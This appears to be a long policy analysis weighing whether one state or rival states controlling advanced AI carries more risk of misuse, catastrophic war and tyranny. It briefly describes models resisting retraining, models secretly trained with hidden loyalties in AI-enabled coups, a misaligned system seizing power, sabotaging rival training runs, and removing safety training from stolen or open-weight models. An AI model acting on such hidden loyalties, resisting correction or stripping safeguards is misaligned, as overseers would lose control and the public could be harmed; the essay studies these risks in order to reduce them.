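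More importantly, *p* may depend on *n*. Governments in a race may skimp on safeguards, which raises *p* for each of them. They may also watch each other for leaks and help to contain an attack, which lowers *p*. Two holders are as safe as one if each is half as likely to cause a catastrophe as a sole holder would be.

It also matters who counts as a holder. Two states that each serve half the world's users have as many potential misusers as one state that serves them all. A government rarely wants to kill people indiscriminately, so *p* is mostly the chance that it lets a dangerous capability reach somebody who does. (A state's own wars and abuses come under *w* and *Q*.)

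### A few governments or everyone

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) contains the best-known argument that wide access to a destructive technology could be fatal. Bostrom imagines that anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Banning these materials would be nearly impossible, and even if only a tiny fraction of people wanted to destroy a city, hundreds might do it. In reality a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make. Bostrom regards this as luck, and suspects that some future invention may be just as destructive but easy to make.

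Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis says that if technology keeps developing, it will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from committing terrible crimes, no authority can reliably make states cooperate, and people's motives vary widely. Some people, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. He defines devastation as an event that kills at least 15% of the world's people or cuts world output by more than half for over a decade. Survivors could recover from some disasters of that size, so those disasters would lower *Q* instead of counting toward *m*.

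Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the residual, which would be over 8,000 people worldwide. If a million random people could each cause a catastrophe alone, and each had a one-in-a-million chance of wanting to, the probability that at least one would do it is 63%. For five people, it is 0.0005%. Governments differ from random individuals, and fear or ambition can lead ordinary governments to use terrible weapons, but this is mainly a risk of war. Nine states have nuclear weapons, and nobody has used one in war since 1945. No terrorist group is believed to have ever had one.

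Bostrom argues that to make a vulnerable world safe, governments would need extremely effective policing and some means of compelling states that refuse to provide it. One of his examples is a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a device that sends video and sound to AI for analysis. It would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world output. A single uncooperative state could leave everyone exposed to an engineered pandemic. Bostrom notes that, for this purpose alone, one superpower able to impose safeguards on the world in an emergency would be enough.

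That is a strong argument for sole control, but only if the hypothesis is true. Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warns against relying too much on governance. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true and whether surveillance or world government would be good overall. He accepts that both could protect despots and that a captured world government might be a permanent disaster. Heavy surveillance could also radicalise people, enlarging the group it is meant to catch.

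Less drastic measures may remove much of the danger. For example, states could let a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order instead of letting anyone buy a machine that makes it. Rival states can adopt such rules without a common ruler, and *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that they have good reason to, since none wants terrorists to have powerful AI. Its proposals include tracking advanced chips, as governments track uranium, and protecting model weights, the numbers that encode what a model has learned. Barnett and Scher rate misuse as high only in their company-led scenario, which also suggests that the number of states matters less than public access.

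### When any one state can act alone

Even if only a few governments control dangerous AI and all of them are careful, one could still release it to everyone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) analyse this kind of decision in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. In one of their examples, each of twenty countries could cool the planet by spraying aerosols into the atmosphere. Nineteen judge this unwise, but the twentieth does it anyway, and the result affects everyone. All twenty want what is best for the world, and none is biased. The most optimistic country determines the outcome, and the more countries there are, the more likely it is that one of them is badly wrong.

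In one model, each state's estimate of an action's value equals the true value plus a normally distributed random error with a standard deviation of 1. If the true value is −1, a single state wrongly judges the action worthwhile 16% of the time. If any state can act alone, the probability that at least one does so rises quickly with the number of states. The model also gives the chance of the opposite mistake, in which no state takes an action whose true value is +1.

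| States able to act alone | Someone takes a harmful action | Nobody takes a beneficial one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 16% |
| 2 | 29% | 2.5% |
| 5 | 58% | 0.01% |
| 20 | 97% | almost 0% |

Having more states that can act independently therefore makes harmful releases more likely and missed opportunities less likely. If releasing a model's weights could at worst kill billions and at best speed up research, avoiding a harmful release matters far more. For a vaccine design or a tool that repairs software, avoiding a missed opportunity may matter more. If every state has a veto, the two probabilities swap, so with two states a harmful action goes ahead 2.5% of the time and a beneficial one fails 29% of the time. A joint project could therefore require unanimity to release a model but let any member share a defence.

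*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* points out that rational agents can correct for the curse. A state that knows others have held back should take their restraint as evidence that it is mistaken. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that when actions are as likely to be good as bad, and their values vary as much as the errors do, each of two states should act only if its estimate of the action's value exceeds 0.54. With four states, the threshold is 1. But this correction requires governments to doubt their own judgement and to believe that the others want the same thing, and governments in an AI race are unlikely to do either.

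*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* makes the more basic objection that history does not clearly support the principle of conformity, under which agents in this position should hold back. Even the people who proposed the principle concede this. Many useful discoveries and disclosures began with someone who went ahead without general consent. This is a good reason not to apply the principle to everything, but it is a weaker reason not to apply it to an irreversible release that might kill billions, because history contains only mistakes that humanity survived.

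The curse also applies within a single state. In the late 1970s, four governments are thought to have known how a hydrogen bomb works, and all four kept it secret. Staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, worked out the mechanism and published it because they thought secrecy was fuelling the Cold War. A state with sole control of AI would still have thousands of engineers and officials who could do something similar.

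### Stolen and published models

Copying a model's weights is much easier than making plutonium. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) explains that a thief who has the weights is effectively in the position of the model's designers and can retrain the model to serve other ends. Hackers have severely breached even the NSA, the CIA, Google and Microsoft, which all spend heavily on security.

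If several countries have projects, a thief can choose the least secure one. A single project leaves only one target, but every excluded government has a strong reason to attack it. Soviet spies in the Manhattan Project helped end the American nuclear monopoly after four years, though Bostrom notes that the Soviet Union would have built a bomb within another year or two without them. Theft by another government would turn sole control into rival control. Theft by a criminal group would be worse for *m*, because the group might sell or publish what it stole.

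Developers also publish weights deliberately. Open-weight models are cheap and private, and outside safety researchers can study them properly. But the developer can no longer monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model, and anyone with some skill can remove its safeguards. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, examined how long open-weight models take to match closed ones at hacking in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months.

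The AI Security Institute compared the models on 70 short tasks and in simulated networks. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task but complied after a few repeated requests. A long run in a simulated network cost about $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with $85 with the closed models Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. The Institute considers the network results weaker evidence than the short-task results because it used only a few networks.

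Sole control has its clearest advantage over rivalry in preventing the open release of models. A state that controlled all advanced AI could forbid publication everywhere, while under rival control the technology can spread if just one government permits it. A country that is behind may want its companies to publish, because free models take customers from the leader. But an agreement among the few states able to build such models could have the same effect as a monopoly, without settling who controls AI in general. Neither a monopoly nor an agreement could recall models that people have already downloaded.

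### What the current models can do

Each leak is more serious if the models are more capable. On 1 December 2026 the AI Security Institute published the results of Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network. Unlike its earlier networks, this one had strong security and no deliberately planted way in. As Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, the network took five months to design, build and secure. Working without human help, OpenAI's models performed as follows:

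| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Progress has been fast. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the AI Security Institute's older and much weaker 32-step network. According to the institute, the model succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average.

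The testers had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results do not show what an ordinary customer could do. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that nobody was defending the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. A real security team might have noticed and stopped the intrusion. But a stolen or open-weight model would also lack working safeguards, so the test is a fair guide to what a thief would gain.

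Models have also improved greatly on tests with real software and hardware, though with more failures. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation by the security company Irregular, GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, compared with 14%, 15% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither solved any challenge in the top category, "Elite". Breaking into one company is far from a global catastrophe, but attacks on many hospitals or power companies at once could do far more damage than any single attack, and a thousand attempts would cost only $168,000 if GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost held.

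A single group that makes a biological weapon might be enough to cause a catastrophe. Bostrom compares a five-person team that needs a year to build a small nuclear bomb with a similar team that needs a year to make a pathogen able to kill billions. Civilisation could probably survive such bombs becoming available, but would probably not last more than a few years after such pathogens did. An advance in biological capability therefore matters more for *m* than a comparable advance in hacking, even if far fewer people can use it.

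Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung review evaluations from 2023 to 2025, whose findings changed over time. An early exercise suggested that language models might make dangerous pathogens easier to obtain. Two studies in 2024 then compared people who had only the internet with people who also had a language model, and found no significant difference in how workable their attack plans were. In 2025, both Anthropic and OpenAI reported evidence that newer models were becoming useful for such work. The 2024 results are a poor guide to the much stronger models of late 2026. Those studies also measured only plans, and an attacker would still need equipment and practical laboratory skill, which remain the main obstacles for most people.

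### Attack and defence

The same AI that finds a flaw in software can help repair it, and defenders have so far made heavy use of this. In November 2026 Richard Horne, head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, said that big technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update and that Linux developers had fixed more than a thousand in a month (Martin 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Horne still expected many more attacks, because AI can find and exploit old weaknesses on a huge scale.

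His colleague Dave Chismon is more pessimistic, arguing in Martin's *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026) that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. In September the record number of repairs had not come with a comparable rise in attacks. But by 24 November the centre had seen a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, partly because capable open models are cheap, according to Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026). The attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses, so ordinary precautions still worked.

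Defence may do better over time if defenders get the best models first, since one repair can protect every computer that installs it. The lag of four to seven months gives them limited time to make these repairs. If the lag held for GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI launched in mid-November 2026, open models would reach similar ability between March and June 2027. The AI Security Institute cautions that open models may not match the latest advances so quickly. Defending against a pathogen is harder, because people have to make and distribute vaccines or protective equipment while the disease spreads.

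A sole controller could slow the spread of attack tools and give defenders everywhere more time. It might also keep some software flaws secret to spy on other countries. Rival states have the same reason to keep flaws secret, and they may also want to use them in a war. But rivals use much of the same software, so a fix that one of them publishes protects the others.

### Safer AI can be easier to misuse

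Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that success in aligning AI could make catastrophic misuse more likely. An AI that ignores its operators is dangerous, but it is also a bad tool for a terrorist, because an attack with many stages requires a system that follows instructions reliably. Alignment research tries to produce such systems.

In principle, an AI that served the interests of everyone who matters morally would avoid this problem, because there would be nobody outside that group for it to harm. But the techniques for giving an AI that goal work for other goals as well. Developers train models on people's ratings of the models' answers, or alter a model's internal activity to make it more honest or obedient. Another group could use the same methods to make a model serve a murderous aim. Training a model to refuse harmful requests helps, but users keep finding ways around this, and a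 small amount of further training can undo it.

The risk of misuse depends largely on whether an AI keeps its original goals, which Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call static alignment, or follows whatever its controllers want next, which they call dynamic alignment. An AI with fixed, decent goals might resist a thief, but it might also resist its designers if they had made a mistake or later changed their minds. An AI that accepts correction is safer in that respect but easier for a thief to redirect. They also warn that partial alignment could be the worst case, because the system could be obedient enough to help in an attack and still liable to escape control.

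This trade-off rarely makes alignment harmful overall. Suppose better techniques cut *a* from 30% to 10% but raise *m* from 2% to 5%. The chance of avoiding both dangers rises from 69% to 86%. The benefit would disappear only if *m* rose to about 24%. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also count it as "misuse" when a government or company uses obedient AI to subjugate everyone else. Here, that outcome counts toward *Q*.

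Under sole control, the state can share alignment methods among its own laboratories while restricting access to the models, so *a* can fall with a fairly small rise in *m*. Rivals face a harder choice, because if one publishes its methods, the other's AI becomes less likely to escape control, but every group with an open-weight model can use them too. They could share the methods privately, but this would make a competitor's AI more useful. A joint project avoids that problem and could require several governments to approve any change to the AI's goals, though a larger staff from more countries would give spies more opportunities. An agreed halt prevents more capable models from being built and then stolen, but existing models stay in circulation, and alignment research during the halt might make them more useful to attackers.

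Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think measures such as slowing the AI race, independent risk assessments and checks on customers can reduce both dangers. A sole controller could impose all of these by law. Rivals would have to agree on the pace of development, but each could check its own customers and secure its own models without an agreement.

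## Which arrangement carries the greater risk of war?

Governments might go to war to stop a rival from getting transformative AI, or later, once one or more of them have it. An attempt at sole control mainly raises the risk of the first kind of war, while rival control leaves the risk of the second in place for as long as the rivalry lasts. Only a catastrophic war counts toward *w*, so *w* depends on how likely a conflict is to start and how likely it is to become catastrophic.

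### Why the weaker state might attack first

War is destructive, so two states that agree on each side's chance of winning should both prefer a settlement that reflects those odds. James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) gives two main reasons why rational states may fight anyway. They may conceal their strength and determination from each other, or be unable to trust each other to keep to a settlement.

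Trust is the bigger problem when one state is about to become much stronger. Suppose a leader in AI and a laggard are in dispute. The laggard has a 30% chance of winning a war, and each side would lose 10% of what is at stake by fighting. The laggard therefore expects 20% from war and the leader expects 60%, so both would prefer any settlement that gives the laggard between 20% and 40%. But if the leader's AI will soon cut the laggard's chance of winning to 15%, the laggard will then expect only 5% from war, and the leader can offer it as little as that. If the laggard doesn't trust the leader to offer more, it does better to fight now for 20%.

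The leader could avoid the war by promising the laggard 25% forever. Unfortunately, nothing would make the leader keep this promise once it was stronger, and the laggard knows this. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. The leader could also make concessions before the balance of power shifts, but there is a limit to what it can give. With the cost of war written as a share of the total stakes, Fearon's condition for a preventive war is

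**δp₂ − p₁ > k(1 − δ)**

Here *p₁* is the rising state's chance of winning a war now, *p₂* is its chance later, *k* is the cost of war to the declining state, and δ is the share of the total stakes that lies after the shift. In the example, *p₁* is 0.7, *p₂* is 0.85 and *k* is 0.1, so war follows if δ is above 0.84. Even if the rising state gave up everything until the shift, this would prevent war only if the period before the shift was worth at least 16% of the total. If dominance is a year away and might last for centuries, that period is worth far less.

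In this model, neither side is greedy or mistaken about the other. The declining state may start a war even if it doesn't expect to be attacked, because it fears the peace it would have to accept later. German leaders had a similar fear of Russia's growing power in 1914, although Fearon thinks this made them more willing to risk war rather than causing the war by itself. *War as a Commitment Problem* traces several kinds of war to large, rapid shifts in power, and an intelligence explosion could be the largest and fastest shift in history.

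Secrecy makes war more likely. In 1904 Russian leaders were almost certain they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put his country's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan could not correct the Russians' mistake without revealing its plans. AI would make this problem worse. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* points out that satellites can show how large a data centre is but not which algorithms it runs. A state that had found a way to disable its rival's air defences could not prove it without prompting the rival to repair them.

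### Does the case for racing defeat itself?

*The Manhattan Trap* argues that the assumptions behind an American race for superintelligence also make the race a bad idea. The argument runs as follows:

1. A race makes sense only if the first state to build superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage, even over nuclear powers.
2. It also makes sense only if states put their survival first and understand what superintelligence could do. Otherwise the United States would have no serious competitor.
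3. A nuclear-armed rival that understands this will see an American project as a threat to its existence, and may attack data centres or chip factories before the project succeeds.
4. An AI that could defeat any army would be extremely dangerous if its developers lost control of it. Its advantage would be decisive only if it improved very fast, which would leave little time to learn how to control it.
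5. The few people who operated it would have a decisive advantage over their own country too, and could end its democracy.
6. Both states would therefore be better off if neither raced.

The paper rejects three ways the United States might avoid the danger in step 3. Rivals might not have noticed the importance of superintelligence, but then there is nobody to race against. The project could be kept secret, but its construction sites, electricity use and staff would probably give it away. Rivals might not attack because they expect to win, but then the race is too close for the leader to spend any time on safety. Good security would stop a rival from keeping up by stealing the research, but it would also give the rival more reason to attack.

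The first of these replies is the weakest. A government might race because its rival has not yet noticed, hoping to be far ahead when it does. Rendall and colleagues find little sign that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, so the United States may have this opportunity. But they also warn that American talk of a race could push China into one, and a government can hardly organise a huge national project without such talk.

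The paper's conclusion that cooperation is achievable depends on its payoffs. Each state gets 10 if neither races and 1 if both do. A state that races alone gets 2, and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state does better by holding back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. This is a trust dilemma, in which each side wants to cooperate if the other will. If racing alone were worth 11, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma, and each state would race whatever the other did. The paper sets the payoff for racing alone low because of the risks of war, loss of control and tyranny. Readers who think those risks are small will not accept such a low payoff.

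Even so, the first premise is a problem for anyone who favours sole control. A more decisive advantage gives the winning state more to gain, but it also gives rivals more reason to attack. If superintelligence would not overcome nuclear deterrence, the race is less likely to cause a war but is also unlikely to produce sole control.

### How likely is a preventive attack?

Rendall and colleagues count war among the three dangers of a race, but they give several reasons to doubt that a rival would attack. Politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it is too late. Cyberattacks might not stop the project, and bombing the data centres of a nuclear power would be extremely risky. Still, the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and a government might take a similar risk if it could see that its rival's AI was in the middle of an intelligence explosion.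 *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* examines three scenarios and also concludes that the probability of war is low in absolute terms.

The worked example helps to explain why. The laggard would do better to submit if war would do it damage worth more than 25% of the stakes, and a nuclear war would do far more damage than that. A rational laggard would therefore attack only if it thought the conflict would stay limited. A catastrophic war would most likely begin with one side launching a limited attack and misjudging how the other would respond.

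A race could make such misjudgements more common. Rendall and colleagues expect it to speed up the automation of warfare, leaving leaders less time to think in a crisis. A weaker nuclear power that was losing ground might even let AI decide when to launch, for which the Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent. A state might also enter a confrontation without knowing that secret cyberattacks had disabled its weapons.

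A laggard may also be unsure whether the leader will dominate it at all. Suppose it keeps 30% of the stakes if the leader never dominates it and 5% if the leader does. It gains from fighting only if it thinks domination is more than 40% likely. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, list three things an adversary of the United States might doubt: that AI can give a decisive advantage, that the United States is on course to get it, and that the United States would use this advantage to threaten the adversary's survival. If the adversary thinks each of these is 75% likely, given the ones before it, it puts the chance of domination at 42% and attacks. At 70% each, the chance falls to 34% and it does not attack, so a little reassurance could prevent a war.

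But a state would find it hard to reassure its rivals. Patell and Guest argue that a decisive advantage could make any penalty for breaking a promise trivial, and that a government's intentions may change once it has such power. Spending money to show goodwill does not help much, because an aggressive state has even more to gain from avoiding an early war and would willingly spend the money too. A state could place assets in escrow and lose them if it broke its promise, but the assets would have to be worth more than domination. It could also build AI that refuses to help attack other countries, but nobody knows how to make such refusals reliable, and a rival would have to verify that the state had no other system that would help. Patell and Guest think several measures together might be enough, especially if the adversary is uncertain to begin with.

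### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* suggests that the threat of attack could keep the peace. Under what it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), any state that tries to gain sole control can expect its rivals to disable its project. The rivals would start by spying on developers. They might then secretly corrupt a model's training so that it performed worse than expected, and later use computer viruses to openly attack data centres or power plants. If this failed, they could use missiles, and finally threaten targets that have nothing to do with AI.

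The paper argues that the leading AI powers are already in roughly this position, because data centres are easy to attack and hard to protect. An underground data centre could take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, and rivals could sabotage it during construction. To prevent sabotage from turning into a wider war, states would make clear in advance how they would respond to particular actions, build data centres far from cities, and allow inspections. This arrangement is modelled on nuclear deterrence, which the superpowers protected with a 1972 treaty limiting missile defences.

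Critics doubt that the comparison holds. A dangerous training run can look much like an ordinary one, whereas a nuclear attack is unmistakable. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* objects that the red lines are unclear and impossible to monitor, and questions whether sabotage could stop a rival's progress. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* adds that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons.

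The online publication AI Frontiers has run articles on both sides. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* notes that nuclear deterrence depends on retaliation, whereas MAIM depends on sabotage before the rival succeeds. A state that waits too long is therefore at its rival's mercy, and one that acts too early has attacked a nuclear power over a false alarm. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, fear confrontations worse than the Cuban missile crisis, partly because the rules would be much less clear.

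*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* defends MAIM by arguing that a bid for total dominance is the real aggression and that sabotage would be self-defence. It also predicts that norms will adapt, as they did to nuclear deterrence. This is a reasonable answer to those who call the threat of sabotage illegitimate, but it doesn't help a government work out what its rival is building.

Small risks of this kind add up. If each of two states has a 5% chance per year of attacking the other's AI, and one attack in ten leads to catastrophe, the risk of catastrophe is about 1% a year and nearly 10% over a decade. Better information could reduce this risk. Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* describes a finding by the political scientists Debs and Monteiro that fully visible military build-ups do not cause preventive wars, because the threat of attack deters states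 from starting the build-up. If so, inspections may reduce the risk of war more than better tools for sabotage would.

A state could also make itself harder to defeat, which would give it less reason to attack a rival that is ahead in AI. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and learn to counter AI-enabled weapons, whether or not it leads in AI.

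### Would a hegemon keep the peace?

If one state did gain secure control of the most capable AI, it might end war between great powers. Fearon compares states to two gunslingers who would both prefer peace but can't trust each other not to shoot first. A sheriff would solve their problem. Similarly, a hegemon, a state powerful enough to impose order on the others, could enforce their agreements and punish attackers. Nothing would make the hegemon keep its own promises, but the other states would have no hope of defeating it, so they would probably submit. Any mistreatment that followed would lower *Q* rather than raise *w*.

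A large lead might also deter war before control is complete. In the worked example, a laggard whose chance of winning has already fallen below 15% expects less than 5% from fighting, so it gives in. The danger is greatest earlier, while the laggard can still do serious damage but expects to lose that ability soon. A lead in AI alone does not end this period, because the laggard needs only enough missiles to destroy the leader's data centres or threaten its cities. Rendall and colleagues report that Fearon expects countermeasures to protect nuclear deterrents even against superintelligence. If so, the period might never end.

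The case for a hegemon therefore depends on how long rivalry would otherwise last. Suppose an attempt at sole control carries a 10% risk of catastrophic war, with no further risk if it succeeds. If it fails, the world returns to rivalry. The table shows how many years rivalry would otherwise have to last for the attempt to be the safer choice.

| Yearly risk of catastrophic war under rivalry | Attempt certain to succeed | Attempt with a 50% chance of success |
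|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 53 years | 100 years |
| 0.5% | 21 years | 40 years |
| 1% | 10 years | 20 years |

These figures are only illustrative, but they show why people who care mainly about the next few decades may disagree with those who care about the next few centuries. They also favour a bid for dominance, because they don't account for two possibilities. A failed bid would probably make the later rivalry more dangerous, and a yearly risk that seems permanent now might fall as states learned to manage it.

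The assumption that the risk of war ends once one state gains control is also doubtful. *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* finds that states are more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. Such attacks have been considered before. *Superintelligence Strategy* notes that the philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Neither attack took place. A sole controller would be tempted to attack whenever another country came close to building its own advanced AI, though a war against a much weaker country is less likely to become a global catastrophe. Rival factions within the controlling state might also fight for control of the AI.

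### How shared control can break down

Fearon points out that a rising state can sometimes avoid war by giving away part of its new strength. In older European diplomacy, states that gained territory were expected to let others make compensating gains. If the leader shared enough of its AI to keep the laggard's chance of winning at 30%, the laggard would have no reason to attack, but the leader would no longer have sole control. A joint project would formalise this exchange, and an agreed halt would prevent the shift in power. Both should therefore carry less risk of war than a race, as long as they last.

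Cheating could end shared control. A member of a joint project might copy the models and develop them secretly, or the host country might seize the computers. The other members would then face a sudden shift in power with little time to respond. Even honest governments may refuse concessions that could be used against them. In 1939 Finland refused to give Stalin a few small islands, partly because it expected him to use them to demand more, and this led to a war that both sides had wanted to avoid. Inspections raise a similar fear because they may expose military secrets.

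Writers also disagree about how to deal with violators. *Superintelligence Strategy* expects states to break any treaty that has no threat of force behind it. Yudkowsky has said that governments should be willing to bomb a data centre that violates a moratorium, even at the risk of war. A halt enforced in this way has some of the dangers of MAIM, although a treaty could define violations in advance and give inspectors the right to check for them. *The Manhattan Trap* considers such strong enforcement unnecessary, because states that understand the dangers of a race will not want to restart it. Their restraint might last for years and then end when a new government took a different view. If a joint project collapsed, its former members could be in a closer race than before, each with a copy of the most advanced models and less trust in the others.

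## How likely is a state with unchecked power to treat all of humanity well?

The probability *b*, that the controller governs for the good of everyone, matters especially under sole control, because no other state could correct a controller that governed badly. The state may or may not stay accountable to its own citizens, and in either case it may or may not treat foreigners well. This gives

**b = cd + (1 − c)u**

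where *c* is the probability that the state stays accountable, *d* is the probability of benevolent conduct if it does, and *u* is the probability of benevolent conduct if it does not. With illustrative values of 0.7, 0.7 and 0.2,

**b = 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.55**

Even if the state were certain to remain accountable to its voters, *b* would rise only to 0.7, because voters may be content with a government that neglects or exploits foreigners, who make up most of the world's people. In this example, adding 0.1 to *d* raises *b* by 0.07, while adding 0.1 to *c* raises it by 0.05. A democracy's attitude to foreigners therefore matters at least as much as its chance of remaining a democracy.

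The state also has to stay accountable for as long as its control lasts. If it has a 1% chance each year of permanently losing accountability, *c* falls to 0.7 after about 35 years and to 0.37 after a century.

The possible winners also differ. Suppose the United States has a 70% chance of winning and scores 0.55, while China has a 30% chance and scores 0.2 because its government does not answer to voters. Weighted by those chances, the average *b* for sole control is about 0.45. Using the same *u* for both countries is crude, though, because a long-established ruling party might behave quite differently from a group that had just overthrown an elected government.

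### How much a state's record reveals

Every government today has selfish reasons to behave well. It needs trading partners and allies, and it fears retaliation. Good conduct under these conditions is weak evidence of how a government would behave without them.

Suppose half of all governments would be benevolent with unlimited power and half would not, and that under today's constraints the benevolent ones behave decently 95% of the time and the others 80% of the time. Seeing a government behave decently then raises the chance that it is benevolent from 50% to only 54%, while seeing it behave badly lowers the chance to 20%. A record of cruelty is therefore more informative than a record of decency.

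Democracies have a much better record on mass violence than dictatorships. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* attributes 60% of deaths from mass violence since 1800 to totalitarian regimes, 30% to authoritarian ones and less than 3% to democracies. Democracies were rare for much of that time, and sorting the deaths by type of regime takes a lot of judgement. The count also leaves out accidental famines, including those in which an elected government neglected its colonies. But the difference is so large that accountability probably explains some of it.

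The count can also leave out harm that democracies help others do. In the Effective Altruism Forum discussion of *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, an Indonesian sociologist points to Indonesia's anti-communist massacres of 1965–66, which killed between 500,000 and a million people with American encouragement and support. A co-author of the essay accepts that the United States bears substantial responsibility, but replies that its officials had to act in secret because their actions violated democratic principles. The US government later declassified documents about the killings, and Americans can now openly condemn them.

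This kind of correction is valuable, but it came far too late for the victims, who had no vote in the United States. A sole controller might act against foreigners long before its public found out. But American officials supported the massacres because they feared communism and the Soviet Union, and a state with no rivals would not have that motive.

### The people a ruler no longer needs

Rulers have always depended on other people. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, officials can delay an order or leak it, and workers can strike. A ruler who expects many of them to refuse may never give the order. If AI and robots can do these people's jobs, this check disappears. Courts and elections might remain, but a court's ruling has little effect if only machines that obey the ruler could enforce it.

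Research on AI-enabled coups examines how a small group could use AI to seize power. A head of government could have police and military AI built to be loyal to one person. An engineer or foreign spy could secretly train a model to serve someone else, and that model might build the same loyalty into the successors it helps develop. A company's leaders could keep their best system for themselves, giving them the equivalent of a huge staff of expert planners and hackers who would never leak to the press.

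Some of the necessary abilities already exist. *Mythos and AI-enabled coups* argues that AI hacking reduces the number of people a coup needs, because a few plotters could disrupt important computer systems at the right moment without overwhelming force. It also predicted that other companies would soon match Claude Mythos, and OpenAI has since done so. But hacking alone doesn't make a country obey, so plotters will need a lot of human help until machines can replace most soldiers and police.

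AI could also become a check on rulers. A model that reliably refused illegal orders might be harder to intimidate than a soldier. Governments could require several institutions to approve any change to military AI, give legislatures and courts AI of their own, and have independent experts search models for hidden loyalties. They would have to do this before anyone attempted a coup. A model that resisted a tyrant's retraining would also be harder to correct, which is a drawback of static alignment.

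A coup could raise *a* as well as lower *b*. A reader commenting on *AI-enabled coups* on the LessWrong forum points out that plotters would have to trust their AI to take power for them, and could not easily have people supervise it at the same time. A misaligned system could then take power for itself.

A tyranny established this way might be permanent. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* observes that internal protest has not brought down the most totalitarian regimes. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, and foreign armies removed the Nazis and the Khmer Rouge. AI surveillance would make protest even harder, and technology that greatly extended a dictator's life could let him rule indefinitely. If one state had sole control of transformative AI, no foreign army would be strong enough to intervene, whereas if rival states shared control, a coup in one would leave the others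 independent.

### Is benevolence cheap?

The most hopeful argument about sole control is that it would cost the controller very little to make everyone rich. World output is now about $14,000 per person a year. If AI made the economy a hundred times larger, 1% of it would give everyone $14,000 a year. Giving everyone $60,000 a year would take about 4%, or about 0.4% if the economy grew a thousandfold.

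A simple model suggests that a slightly altruistic ruler would pay. Suppose satisfaction rises with the logarithm of wealth, so that every doubling is worth the same. The ruler gives a share *x* of output to everyone else and cares *h* times as much about their satisfaction as about its own. It therefore maximises log(1 − *x*) + *h* log(*x*), which gives

**x = h / (1 + h)**

If *h* is 0.01, the ruler gives away about 1% of output. This share stays constant as the economy grows, so the amount people receive grows too. A ruler with no concern for others gives nothing, however rich it becomes.

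Competition might prevent such generosity, because a state that gave resources away could fall behind one that spent everything on growth and weapons. A sole controller would not have this problem. *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* argues that people with an obedient superintelligence and no rivals would feel safer than anyone in history, should be expected to act better, and might become better people over time. The essay puts the risk of very bad outcomes in that case at 1–10%, but it considers widely shared access to powerful AI unlikely to stay stable.

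Foreign aid gives some idea of how generous rich states are when they have little to gain. The OECD's *Preliminary official development assistance levels in 2025* (2026) reports that 34 mostly rich countries gave 0.26% of their combined national income. According to an OECD press release (2026), this was down from 0.34% in 2024, and the 23.1% fall in real terms was the largest on record. Only Denmark, Luxembourg, Norway and Sweden exceeded the United Nations target of 0.7%. American aid fell by 56.9% to $29 billion, or about 0.1% of national income, which is now the smallest share among the 34, according to the German broadcaster DW.

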